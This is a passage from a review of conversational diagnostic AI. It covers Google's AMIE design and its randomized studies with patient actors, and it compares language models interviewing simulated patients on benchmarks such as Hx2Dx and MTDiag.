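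These transcripts had two drawbacks. They left out many diseases, and people talking in a room interrupt each other, use slang and refer to things a reader cannot see. Tu and colleagues therefore had the model generate consultations of its own through self-play, in which a model practises with copies of itself. AMIE played every part:

1. *Writing the case.* For a given disease, the system retrieved 60 passages from the web about who gets it, what the symptoms are and how doctors manage it. After a filter had removed irrelevant passages, AMIE wrote a vignette, a short description of an invented patient together with the diagnosis and a management plan.
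2. *Holding the consultation.* One copy of AMIE played the patient and another the doctor, while a moderator decided when the conversation had reached a natural end.
3. *Criticising it.* A critic that knew the diagnosis told the doctor how to improve, and also assessed its empathy, professionalism and coherence.
4. *Trying again.* The doctor started over with the same patient, keeping the earlier conversation for reference. The system went through this cycle of criticism and repetition twice.
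5. *Retraining.* The improved dialogues joined the training data for the next round of fine-tuning, and the resulting model went back to practising.

Steps 2 to 4 form the inner loop, which improves individual dialogues. Step 5 closes the outer loop, which improves the model. Each round of the outer loop produced 11,686 dialogues covering 5,230 conditions, with four for each common condition and two for each rarer one. According to an auto-rater, the inner loop improved the dialogues on four items from the PACES form.

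Tu and colleagues also filtered out unsuccessful dialogues, such as those in which the doctor agent failed to produce an accurate differential. They could automate this because every vignette came with its diagnosis. But the filter checked only the result, so it would keep a dialogue in which the doctor agent correctly guessed the disease from the opening complaint.

In the inner loop, the doctor begins its second attempt with the patient's earlier answers and advice from a critic that has access to the diagnosis. It may therefore ask about the decisive symptom straight away. Dialogues like this could teach a model which questions suit which disease, but it is less clear that they teach it to choose questions when the disease is unknown.

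For fine-tuning, Tu and colleagues picked about three of the doctor's turns and three of the patient's from each dialogue and trained the model to produce each one from the conversation up to that point. This dialogue training did not teach the model to write down a differential diagnosis or its reason for asking a question.

### The reasoning before each reply

The differential comes in when AMIE is talking to a patient. Before every reply, the first version makes three calls to the model, each using the output of the one before:

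- *Analysis.* The model summarises the patient's symptoms and history, writes a current differential, notes what information is missing, and states how confident it is and how urgent the case looks.
- *Response.* It drafts a reply with further questions. If the case seems urgent it recommends immediate action, and if it is confident enough it presents the differential.
- *Refinement.* It revises the draft to remove factual errors and repetition, and to improve the empathy and layout.

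AMIE is instructed to produce a differential at every turn, so it has hypotheses from its first reply onwards. The doctors in the Michigan State and McMaster studies also formed hypotheses early, but we can't tell from this whether the model would have formed any without being told to.

### A running record and five phases

The version that Brodeur and colleagues tested in their Boston clinic used Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning. They adapted its prompts using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients. Throughout a consultation, this version keeps a record with four main parts: a summary of the patient, a working differential, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. The first version produced much of this material, but this one carries it from turn to turn and uses it to help decide when the conversation should move on.

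The consultation has five phases: intake, history-taking, diagnostic validation, delivering the assessment, and wrap-up. Brodeur and colleagues developed them from the three-phase design in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, which calls this approach "state-aware" because the state of the record controls the dialogue. To see how the phases fit together, suppose a 41-year-old woman types that she has a round red patch behind her knee.

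**Intake.** AMIE greets the patient, asks for basic details such as her age, and establishes the chief complaint. The record now contains one symptom and a long list of missing details, including when the patch appeared and whether it itches.

**History-taking.** AMIE is instructed to generate questions from its current hypotheses and the gaps in its information, not from a fixed list. The woman says the patch appeared five days ago, has grown every day and hardly itches. The differential might now include ringworm (a fungal infection), eczema, a reaction to an insect bite, and Lyme disease. Because ticks spread Lyme disease, time outdoors is worth asking about, and she remembers walking through long grass two weeks ago.

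In the three-phase design, a decision module uses a separate query to the language model to check whether the conversation and the preliminary differential diagnosis provide enough information to end history-taking. If not, AMIE asks another question.

**Diagnostic validation.** AMIE now asks questions to separate the conditions on the list. Ringworm usually has a scaly edge, while the rash of Lyme disease is usually smooth and may come with fever or aching. The woman reports a smooth patch and aching joints, so Lyme disease should move up the list. AMIE then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections. She says the walk was three weeks ago, which still fits Lyme disease because the rash can take up to a month to appear. Another decision module judges whether the differential has been tested enough to share.

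When AMIE delivers its assessment, it presents Lyme disease as the most likely diagnosis, with ringworm and a bite reaction as alternatives. In the clinic study, it had to word these tentatively, as possibilities for the patient to discuss with her doctor.

**Wrap-up.** AMIE checks that the patient has understood and answers her questions. She now mentions that the family dog has a bald, scaly patch. People can catch ringworm from pets, so AMIE may still revise its assessment. She decides when to end the conversation, and her doctor receives the transcript and a summary.

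*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes similar triggers for another version of AMIE. This version leaves its first phase once it has enough information for an initial differential diagnosis, and leaves the validation phase once its confidence in a refined diagnosis is high. It also leaves either phase if it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

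These triggers depend on the model's own judgement, so an overconfident model will stop asking too soon, which is how premature closure would arise in this design. The turn limit, by contrast, can end the questioning while the model still considers the case open. A separate validation phase gives AMIE another chance to catch a mistake, but most of its questions concern conditions already on the list. If Lyme disease had not been on the list, AMIE might not have asked about aching joints.

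### Whether the structure helps

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* reports a test of the three-phase design on simulated patients. One system used the full framework. The other used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with medical instructions but without the phase changes and the questioning driven by uncertainty. Top-1 accuracy on three of the four datasets was as follows:

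| Material in the case | Without the framework | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Clinical documents | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Heart tracings (PTB-XL) | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The framework improved results on all three, but the plain model achieved most of that performance without it. The comparison removed several parts of the framework at once, so the gain could have come from better notes or more computation per reply rather than from the order of the phases. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote the patient scenarios and scored the results, which is another reason to treat the size of the gain with caution.

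### Images, repeat visits, oversight and video

The clinic version worked only with text. The multimodal version could have asked the woman for a photo of her knee, and for another from a different angle or in better light. It can also request an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) or documents such as laboratory reports. When the model receives an image, it is instructed to describe the relevant features, such as the shape, colour and distribution of a rash. Those findings go into the record and can change the differential.

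For care over several visits, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* divides the work between two agents. A dialogue agent talks to the patient and replies within seconds. A management agent has up to about a minute to plan the patient's care. It searches 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one plan with citations. The agents share a record that carries over between visits. This version is an exception to the move away from medical training. Its developers fine-tuned the dialogue agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, on simulated consultations and other medical data, then trained it further on human and AI preferences between responses.

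The designers compare the two agents to System 1 and System 2 in dual-process theory. The comparison fits their difference in speed but describes their reasoning less well, because even the "intuitive" agent plans, drafts and revises each reply in writing, whereas a dermatologist can recognise a rash at a glance.

Vedadi and colleagues designed their version of AMIE for settings where a physician must approve any diagnosis. It takes a history and tests possible diagnoses but does not share them with the patient. A separate guardrail agent checks every reply for individual medical advice and can try up to three times to remove it. After the conversation, another agent writes a clinical note, and a physician can edit it, approve a message to the patient or ask for a follow-up consultation.

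The agent writes the note in a fixed order: what the patient reported, any objective findings, the assessment and the plan. Vedadi and colleagues say this matches the workflow physicians described in interviews. But the agent works from the finished transcript, so it explains the differential only after all the questions have been asked, and its explanation may not match the reasoning behind those questions.

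Live video requires quick replies, because a patient on a call will not wait while a model generates a long chain of reasoning. The system in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* therefore runs three agents in parallel. The Talker speaks to the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video. The Perception agent processes a longer stretch and logs signs such as a cough. The Planner keeps the summary, differential, plan and a list of "milestones", such as finding out exactly when chest pain began or asking the patient to move a shoulder. It can add, remove and reorder milestones as the conversation develops.

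The Planner updates in the background, at most once every ten seconds of dialogue, and the Talker uses the most recent update. The Talker may therefore ask its next question before the Planner has processed the patient's last answer. Anyone studying these records would have to check the timing before concluding that a change in the differential prompted a particular question.

### Where the order comes from

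Brodeur and colleagues gave each phase its own prompts and internal logic, so an orderly transcript from their clinic doesn't show that the model came to reason in stages by itself. After 50 encounters, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, and they didn't have to redesign the phases.

Developers also choose when hypotheses appear. The first version writes a differential before every reply. The multimodal version waits until it has some baseline information, and its developers can set how often it updates the differential. Vedadi and colleagues' system starts adding an updated differential to the prompt at each turn when it reaches the validation phase. When these systems are compared with Pelaccia's emergency physicians, differences in how early the systems appear to form hypotheses come from their instructions.

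The prompts leave the model to decide how much more likely a smooth, spreading rash makes Lyme disease, and which question would best distinguish it from ringworm. Brodeur and colleagues logged the differential at every turn, so it is possible to check whether it improved as patients answered. Because AMIE uses the record to choose its next question, researchers could also replace Lyme disease with eczema in the record, leave the conversation unchanged and see whether AMIE asks something different. Only the developers and their partners can currently do this with the clinic version, since Brodeur and colleagues have withheld the code and prompts, partly because of the risks of unsupervised medical use.

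## Randomized studies with patient actors

Google has tested five versions of AMIE on patient actors, and each got better ratings than clinicians who worked through the same scenarios. The strength of this evidence depends on who the clinicians were, how they had to work and what the actors were told to say.

### The first study

Tu and colleagues took 75 of their 159 scenarios from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the United Kingdom. They left out children, psychiatric illness and hospital inpatients. The 20 primary care physicians, ten each from India and Canada, had a median of seven years' experience after residency. The 20 actors were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners with OSCE experience, so they knew more medicine than most patients do. Three specialists from a pool of 33 rated each case. The researchers took the majority vote on whether a diagnosis was correct and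 the median for the other ratings.

AMIE's differential was significantly more accurate than the physicians' at every list length from one diagnosis to ten (P < 0.002 throughout). The paper plots the accuracies without giving the percentages, so readers have to estimate the size of the difference from the curves.

Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 items. The exceptions were whether the doctor gave appropriate advice about escalating care and whether the doctor made anything up. The actors rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 items. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied to only 46 cases and showed no significant difference. The actors' items overlap a good deal, because an actor who liked a conversation will probably rate it highly for politeness, listening and honesty. The 25 favourable items therefore amount to far fewer than 25 separate findings.

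The lead in accuracy was uneven across specialties:

| Specialty | Scenarios | P for top-1 accuracy | Values of k with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory medicine | 32 | 0.0004 | All |
| Internal medicine | 16 | 0.0016 | All |
| Neurology | 32 | 0.28 | 6 to 10 |
| Cardiology | 31 | 0.09 | None |
| Obstetrics, gynaecology and urology | 15 | 0.29 | None |
| Gastroenterology | 33 | 0.45 | None |

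Top-1 accuracy differed significantly in only two specialties, which supplied 48 of the 159 scenarios. The other groups were so small that a moderate difference could have gone undetected, so the table doesn't show that AMIE and the physicians were equally good at cardiology. The neurology result is weaker than it looks, because the difference becomes significant only when the top six diagnoses are counted, and many of the physicians' lists were shorter than that.

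AMIE at least matched the physicians in every specialty group except obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. The 2024 preprint, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, had reported that AMIE matched or surpassed them in every specialty, with the same number of scenarios in this group. Because the finding changed between the two versions of the paper, it is too unreliable to base conclusions on. AMIE's overall lead was more consistent, with significantly higher accuracy than the physicians in both the 77 cases that actors performed in Canada and the 82 they performed in India.

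### Photos, heart tracings and documents

*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) used 105 new scenarios. Actors could now upload a skin photo, an electrocardiogram or a document such as a laboratory report to the text chat. They held 210 consultations, half with AMIE and half with one of 19 primary care physicians from India and Canada. Eighteen specialists rated the consultations, again with three specialists per case.

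The researchers wanted cases in which neither the picture nor the history was enough by itself. They chose skin photos and heart tracings that experts had found hard to label, and had specialists check that the history supplied what the image lacked. For half the tracings and documents, actors uploaded a smartphone photo of a computer screen. The scenario writers made up the histories after choosing the images, so a history may not match what happened to the person in the photo.

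AMIE's differentials were more accurate overall (P < 0.001). Specialists also rated AMIE higher on 7 of 9 items about handling images and on 29 of 32 other items. When accuracy was split by type of material, AMIE's lead was significant only for documents, which were also the easiest cases for both sides. As the researchers suggest, this may be because each type had fewer cases. The overall accuracy result still calls for caution because an auto-rater, not the specialists, decided which diagnoses were correct. The analysis also combined results for lists of one to ten diagnoses, so any difference in list length could have affected the result.

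Low-quality images reduced accuracy for both AMIE and the physicians, but the physicians' accuracy fell more. Both were also more accurate in consultations where the specialists thought the image had been used properly in the reasoning. This improvement was similar for AMIE and the physicians, so it can't explain AMIE's lead, although the paper takes it as confirmation that the lead came partly from the images. The specialists also knew the correct diagnosis, which may have influenced how they judged the reasoning.

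### Repeat visits and supervised consultations

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 primary care physicians with the version of AMIE that has separate dialogue and management agents. The study used 100 scenarios and followed each patient over three visits. At each follow-up, the actor presented new symptoms, test results or responses to treatment. In many scenarios the patient had several diseases or was not entirely truthful.

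Of the five studies, this one comes closest to testing whether AMIE revises a diagnosis as the evidence changes, but most of its ratings are about treatment. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate for 95% of patients at the first visit and 98% at the third, compared with 72% and 81% for the physicians. These figures are indirect evidence that AMIE's diagnoses were sound, because a plan is unlikely to be appropriate if the diagnosis is badly wrong. They do not show that AMIE revised its diagnoses when it should have, since it could have got most of them right at the first visit.

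Vedadi and colleagues tested the version of AMIE that takes a history but leaves all individual advice to a supervising physician. They put the same restriction on a group of primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. Independent physicians judged that AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses than either group across 60 text consultations. The decisions made after the supervisor's review were also better when AMIE had prepared the case.

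The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many ratings. Vedadi and colleagues think this could be because they were more familiar with this kind of limited interview and had been in practice longer on average. They also say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, since none of them had trained for this way of working.

### Live video

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* compared AMIE with ten US primary care physicians on video calls. Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios three times each: with AMIE by video, with a physician by video, and with AMIE by text. Twenty other primary care physicians evaluated the consultations.

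| Measure | AMIE by video | Physicians by video | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 91% | 77% | 0.039 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 98% | 90% | 0.18 |
| History-taking | 86% | 78% | 0.001 |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% | < 0.001 |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 47% | < 0.001 |

The last three rows give the share of points earned on a checklist written for each scenario. Conversations lasted about nine minutes in both groups, so AMIE's higher scores were not due to longer conversations.

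The largest gap between AMIE and the physicians was in examination. AMIE talked patients through physical tests, such as moving a joint or pressing on the abdomen, while the physicians relied mostly on questions. They may have been following their habits from the clinic, where they can examine a patient by hand. The examinations raised AMIE's scores but apparently led to few extra correct diagnoses, since the text version was about as accurate without them. The researchers suggest that the scenarios may have become too easy to show a difference between the two versions, and that a good history is enough to diagnose most outpatients.

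The evaluators' comments describe some mistakes that the average scores don't show. In one consultation, the actor moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE didn't detect the error. In others, AMIE gave no advice about red flags, the signs that a patient may need urgent care.

### Whether the physicians had a fair chance

The most common objection to the earlier studies is that physicians rarely hold live consultations by text. Tu and colleagues accept this, and they don't regard the two practice sessions their physicians had as proper training. They defend the format by arguing that most people use language models through text chat and that both sides had the same restriction. But the same restriction can disadvantage one side more than the other. The nurse practitioners' good results in Vedadi's study may reflect this, though their longer experience could also explain them.

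The video study is the best evidence so far on whether slow typing explains AMIE's lead. The physicians could see and hear the patient on a familiar kind of call, and AMIE's first diagnosis was still correct more often than theirs. Slow typing therefore can't be the whole reason for AMIE's lead, though it could explain some of the lead in the first study. Comparing the size of the two leads would not isolate the effect of text, because the video version of AMIE ran on much newer models. Isolating that effect would require physicians to consult both by text and by video, which they did only in the video study's pilot, with 20 scenarios.

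AMIE's longer messages may also have raised its ratings for empathy. Tu and colleagues liken this to the finding that patients are more satisfied when a doctor spends more time with them. On video, where both sides spoke and the calls were equally long, the actors' ratings for empathy did not differ significantly. They rated the physicians higher on building rapport and partnership, but not significantly so. These results are consistent with length having inflated AMIE's ratings in the text studies, although a synthetic voice may also have made AMIE seem colder. The physicians also had to keep their cameras off, which probably reduced their rapport with the actors.

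The evaluators disagreed with the actors and gave AMIE 82% for empathy and the physicians 71%. Google's announcement of the study, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), states that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the physicians, but the paper reports the opposite tendency.

One referee of the repeat-visit study, a physician, also raised doubts about the physicians in it. In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, the referee was troubled by a sample conversation in which the doctor jumped to a conclusion about a case of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions. Other physicians who saw the conversation shared the concern. The doctor in a second sample behaved much more normally. The referee asked the researchers to release all the scenarios with their grades. Liévin and colleagues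 published every scenario with AMIE's output, but they published the physicians' conversations and the grades for only two, so readers can't tell how common performances like the first were.

The video study had a small sample of ten physicians, each of whom handled about ten scenarios. The statistical tests compared AMIE and the physicians scenario by scenario, which accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not in the choice of physicians. If eight of the physicians had been right 86% of the time and the other two only 40%, the average would match the 77% in the study, and those two would account for most of AMIE's 14-point lead. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the lead (P = 0.039) might not be statistically significant in a test that accounted for differences between physicians.

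Another referee asked how a difference of 100% to 98% on advice about follow-up in the repeat-visit study could have a P value below 0.001. The published paper reports 100% and 97%, from 100 scenarios, and still gives P < 0.001. If AMIE did better in three scenarios and worse in none, the test named in the paper (McNemar's) can't give a value below about 0.08. The large differences between AMIE's plans and the physicians' don't depend on this figure, but the small differences in that paper are worth rechecking.

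The same referee asked whether it was fair to judge Canadian and Indian doctors by British guidelines. Liévin and colleagues replied that the physicians had the guidelines throughout the study and could consult them for as long as they liked after each conversation, but conceded that doctors don't normally work this way.

All five studies come from Google. Referees have been able to try the system, but other researchers can't rerun the comparisons because they don't have its code or model weights. Independent confirmation also seems scarce. The video paper cites three earlier studies in which an AI system matched or beat primary care physicians in text consultations, and all three are Google's.

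### Patients who follow a script

Much of primary care consists of ruling out disease, but only ten scenarios in the first study mainly described patients with no new worrying diagnosis, such as someone whose constipation had cleared up. AMIE seemed to do better on these as well, though ten cases are too few to tell (P = 0.19 for top-1 accuracy). These scenarios appear to have been added late, since the preprint had 149 scenarios and the published version has two more in each of the five specialties that contain these cases.

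Tu and colleagues call the shortage of healthy patients an important limitation. A doctor who always suspects disease would lose almost no accuracy in a study where nearly everyone is ill, but would send healthy people for unnecessary tests in a clinic. Later studies also included some normal or resolved cases, but their main accuracy figures combine these with the other cases, so a tendency to overdiagnose could go unnoticed.

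Scripted cases are also tidier than real illness. The referee who criticised the physicians thought one of the repeat-visit scenarios "really contrived" because phaeochromocytoma, the rare adrenal tumour the patient had, doesn't usually present so obviously. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed their cases to have definite answers, and that the cases involved little of the searching through old records that real patients require. The video study could use only scenarios an actor could perform, which excluded skin disease, and the researchers had trouble recruiting older actors for illnesses common in old age.

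A script gives AMIE and the physician much the same patient, but it may favour a conventional interview. The actor has prepared answers to the questions the scenario's writer expected, so an unusual but well-aimed question may get only a vague reply. This would affect an experienced physician who takes shortcuts more than it would affect a system that works through a standard history.

Actors also report their symptoms well. When Tu and colleagues varied the behaviour of computer-simulated patients, AMIE diagnosed those with low English literacy less accurately. Actors with medical training are a poor test of that weakness. Real patients may also behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Reis and colleagues, cited in the video paper, found that people describe their symptoms less well when they believe they are writing to a chatbot and not a physician. AMIE's voice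 revealed that it was a machine on the video calls, but actors following a script were less free to change how they described their symptoms.

### From the diagnosis back to the reasoning

AMIE and the physicians faced the same scenarios, so the studies are good evidence that AMIE diagnosed these cases more accurately than these physicians did. They can't establish how accurate AMIE would be in ordinary care, where patients have no script and many have nothing seriously wrong. The scores also don't show whether AMIE asked better questions or drew better conclusions from the same replies, so Tu and colleagues had to analyse the transcripts separately to find out.

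AMIE gave its final differential after the conversation, when it no longer had to reply within seconds. In the video study, it used the extra time to write several drafts and combine them. The 91% accuracy therefore depends on both the conversation and this later step, and the working differential that guided AMIE's questions during the call may have had a different accuracy.

One of the referees of the repeat-visit study asked whether AMIE's abilities came from its medical design or from the underlying Gemini model. Liévin and colleagues examined this with simulated patients and an auto-rater. The design makes the model plan, draft and revise each reply. It substantially improved history-taking on most criteria with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model used in the study, but did little or nothing for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prescribed steps may therefore matter less as models improve, either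 because newer models already do something similar unprompted or because they don't need to, though the ratings alone can't show which.

AMIE's reasoning traces might help, but they also contain errors. In one published example, AMIE's analysis of a patient with depression included an irrelevant plan to explain the warning signs of heart attack and stroke. The final management plan was appropriate. The researchers present this as an advantage of having traces, because a reader can find mistakes that never reach the patient. The referee who had criticised the physicians asked how often such mistakes occur and how often they lead to a wrong answer. The published paper leaves those counts to future work. The example also raises doubts about whether the traces are faithful, since either a later stage corrected the mistake or the mistaken step had little influence on the final plan.

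That referee also tried AMIE and found it slow. It asked many questions, "reminding me of a medical student without diagnostic abilities", and the referee wanted more discerning ones that would lead towards a differential. This is one physician's impression of a test system, and it doesn't contradict the specialists' high marks for history-taking, because their form mostly measures coverage.

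## Language models questioning computer-simulated patients

An interviewer can reach a wrong diagnosis because it never learned the decisive facts or because it drew the wrong conclusion from them. Researchers can begin to separate these causes by having the same model diagnose the same case twice. The model first reads the complete file, as in a static test. It then starts again with little more than the chief complaint and has to get the rest by questioning a simulated patient. Its medical knowledge is the same both times, so any drop in accuracy has to come from something about the conversation.

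### The first comparisons

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a test called CRAFT-MD by turning 2,000 written cases, most of them from medical licensing questions, into conversations. GPT-4 diagnosed 48.6% of cases correctly when it read them and 26.4% when it had to question a simulated patient. With four answer options, accuracy fell by a similar amount between the two settings, from 82.0% to 62.7%.

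Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *MediQ* that GPT-3.5 answered fewer exam questions correctly when it could question a simulated patient first (42.2%) than when it had only the patient's age, sex and chief complaint (45.6%). Larger models asked more questions than smaller ones, but in most cases none of them asked any.

Newer models do ask simulated patients questions. In the largest recent test of this kind, GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, but it still lost 44% of its accuracy when it had to conduct the interview itself. GPT-4 had lost about the same proportion on a different and probably easier set of cases.

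### A thousand published cases

In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 1992 and 2026. The model receives a one-sentence referral with the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. At each turn it can question the simulated patient, request an examination or test, or commit to a diagnosis. A separate agent looks up the results of tests that the original doctors ran and reports all others as unavailable. After 50 turns, the model must give a diagnosis.

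In the static version, the same model receives the patient's whole script and every test result, including the images, at once. The table shows how often each model's diagnosis was correct or partly correct. "Partly correct" means that the model found the right category or mechanism of disease but not the specific condition.

| Model | Complete file | Conversation | Loss in points | Conversation, fully correct only |
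|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 32.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 7.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 6.3% |

All seven models were much less accurate when they had to question simulated patients than when they were given complete files, and their ranking changed. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with complete files but third when it had to ask questions. Measuring the losses in percentage points also understates the differences between models. Ministral and Luna lost similar amounts, but Ministral's loss was 61% of its original accuracy, a larger share than Luna's.

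Ravenda and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. They tested no Claude models at all, and several of the models they did test are the faster, cheaper members of their families. Current models may therefore score higher than 54.4%, the best conversational result in the table.

The size of the loss also depends on how much the complete file reveals. The file contains the tests that the treating doctors chose to run, sometimes including the biopsy that established the diagnosis, whereas a model in the conversation has to request that biopsy itself. The loss therefore reflects how well the model orders tests as well as how well it questions the patient. Some of the older reports may also be in the models' training data. A model would recognise a complete file more easily than a few scattered answers, so memorisation would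 probably exaggerate the loss.

Hindsight may also inflate static scores, because the people who write up a case usually know how it ended. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured this with hospital records of emergency admissions. Four language models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, and 39.7% from summaries of the kind that benchmarks use. Deleting the names of diagnoses from the texts left the gap unchanged. Hindsight probably explains only part of this 14-point gap, because the triage records lack the history that a doctor would have taken on arrival. In Hx2Dx, the patient's script also comes from a finished write-up, but only the model with the complete file gets all of it.

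### Exchanging interviews

To find out whether the weaker models asked poor questions or reasoned poorly, Ravenda and colleagues took the interviews that GLM 5.3 Flash had conducted, removed its diagnoses, and had the other six models finish the consultations. Accuracy rose for all six. Llama 4 Scout went from 23.6% to 48.0%, Ministral from 21.9% to 45.9% and Gemma from 25.7% to 44.9%, so each of these weak interviewers recovered about two thirds or slightly more of its lost accuracy. GPT-6 Luna rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own 54.4%, though the difference from GLM was not statistically significant.

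This is the best evidence so far that poor questioning, and not just poor reasoning, makes these models miss diagnoses. But besides the patient's answers and the test results, the transcripts included GLM's written descriptions of the X-rays and other images, which a weaker model might have misread. GLM's questions also revealed some of its reasoning. A doctor who asks whether it hurts to chew has probably thought of giant cell arteritis, and anyone who reads the transcript can pick up the idea. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GLM's reasoning. Ravenda and colleagues could test this by passing on the facts without the questions.

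Even with GLM's interviews, the six models scored 10 to 28 points lower than they did with the complete file. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to evidence that GLM never obtained. Missing evidence probably explains much of it, but a transcript of up to 50 turns is also harder to use than an orderly file, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### A headache and the wrong questions

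In MTDiag, a dataset by Chouayfati and colleagues, a patient with a three-week headache has giant cell arteritis. The interviewer that misses it starts with a reasonable guess of migraine or tension headache, asks about stress, screen time, fluid intake and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

None of these questions helps much to distinguish a tension headache from arteritis. Suppose, with invented figures, that the opening complaint leaves the probability of arteritis at 5%, and that 40% of patients with arteritis have jaw pain when chewing, against 4% of patients with other headaches. Jaw pain would then have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the patient reported it, the odds of arteritis would rise from about 0.053 to 0.53 and the probability from 5% to about 34%, so the interviewer would have to exclude arteritis. The question about screen time probably has a likelihood ratio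 close to 1, so its answer would have left the probability at about 5%.

The interviewer could have interpreted every answer correctly and still have missed the arteritis because it asked the wrong questions. A researcher could check this by giving it a transcript in which someone had asked about the patient's jaw, scalp and vision. If it then diagnosed arteritis, the problem was what it had asked, but if it still diagnosed a tension headache, it had also failed to use the answers. *DIPSY* (2026), a test with simulated psychiatric patients, likewise distinguishes wrong diagnoses that the interview supports from those that it doesn't.

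MTDiag is designed to detect such faults automatically, by linking each question to a code in a standard medical vocabulary. Its cases come from three sources: 1.3 million synthetic patients from the DDXPlus dataset, about 68,000 real emergency patients from a Boston hospital's records (MIMIC-IV), and 415 cases from published reports of mostly rare or unusual illness. Besides the final diagnosis and the coverage of relevant symptoms, Chouayfati and colleagues propose to measure:

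- **Distance from the right answer.** The International Classification of Diseases puts tension headache in its chapter on the nervous system and giant cell arteritis in the one on muscles and joints, so this error counts as severe.
- **Anchoring.** All the interviewer's questions concerned migraine and tension headache, and none tested an alternative.
- **Harm.** The error delays treatment for a disease that can cause permanent blindness.

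The distance measure is crude because the classification largely groups diseases by body system, so two conditions that doctors easily confuse can be in different chapters. Until someone tests current models on these cases, nobody knows how often they would make this mistake.

### Other reasons for the loss

Some models also fail to use answers the patient has already given. Johri and colleagues tested this by rewriting each finished conversation as a single paragraph, without adding any facts. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy it had lost. When the questions had no answer options, the rewriting made no significant difference.

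Li and colleagues found a larger effect with GPT-3.5. When they removed repeated questions and turned the dialogue into a paragraph, the model's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.9%, above its score without any questions. The answers had therefore contained useful information that the model couldn't use when it was presented as a dialogue. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that spreading the answer options of clinical questions over several turns also lowered accuracy, on average across 17 models. The models had nothing to find out from a patient in that test, so poor questioning cannot explain the drop.

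Early stopping hurt the older models. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's conversations about skin disease judged that it had taken a complete history in 71% of them. They could identify a single most likely diagnosis by the time it stopped in only 53%. Li and colleagues had models rate their confidence before each turn and answer only when the rating passed a threshold. Raising the threshold led to more questions and more correct diagnoses, which is good evidence that these models had been stopping too soon.

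In newer models, however, stopping the interview too early does not seem to explain wrong diagnoses. In Hx2Dx, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma both used nearly all their turns, yet their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. But difficult cases tend to produce both long interviews and wrong answers, so these averages could hide some cases in which a model stopped too early. A direct test would make models continue after they had committed to a diagnosis and count how many wrong diagnoses they corrected.

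Even a model that asks many questions can settle on an answer too readily. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared a language model with clinicians in 16 interviews with simulated patients. On average, the clinicians marked half of the assessment items as unclear or not addressed, while the model was more likely to commit to an answer.

Finally, the simulated patient may cause the loss. The one in Hx2Dx answers only what the model asks. Many real patients would mention more unprompted, so the loss would probably be smaller with them.

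Other simulated patients invent facts. When Li and colleagues gave their patient the simplest instructions, the record supported only 56% of its statements. Making it choose from a list of facts raised this to 89%. When asked about a symptom the case file didn't mention, Johri and colleagues' patient sometimes denied having it, which an interviewer would reasonably take as evidence against a disease. Johri and colleagues think this may have lowered the interviewing models' scores. Measuring the effect would require testing the same interviewers with several simulated patients. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that did this and found that the interviewers' scores changed substantially.

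### Training models to gather evidence

Ravenda and colleagues suggest that models interview poorly because their training mostly rewards correct answers to questions that already include all the necessary information. Several groups have tried to also reward models for seeking evidence, mostly using small models that take little compute to train.

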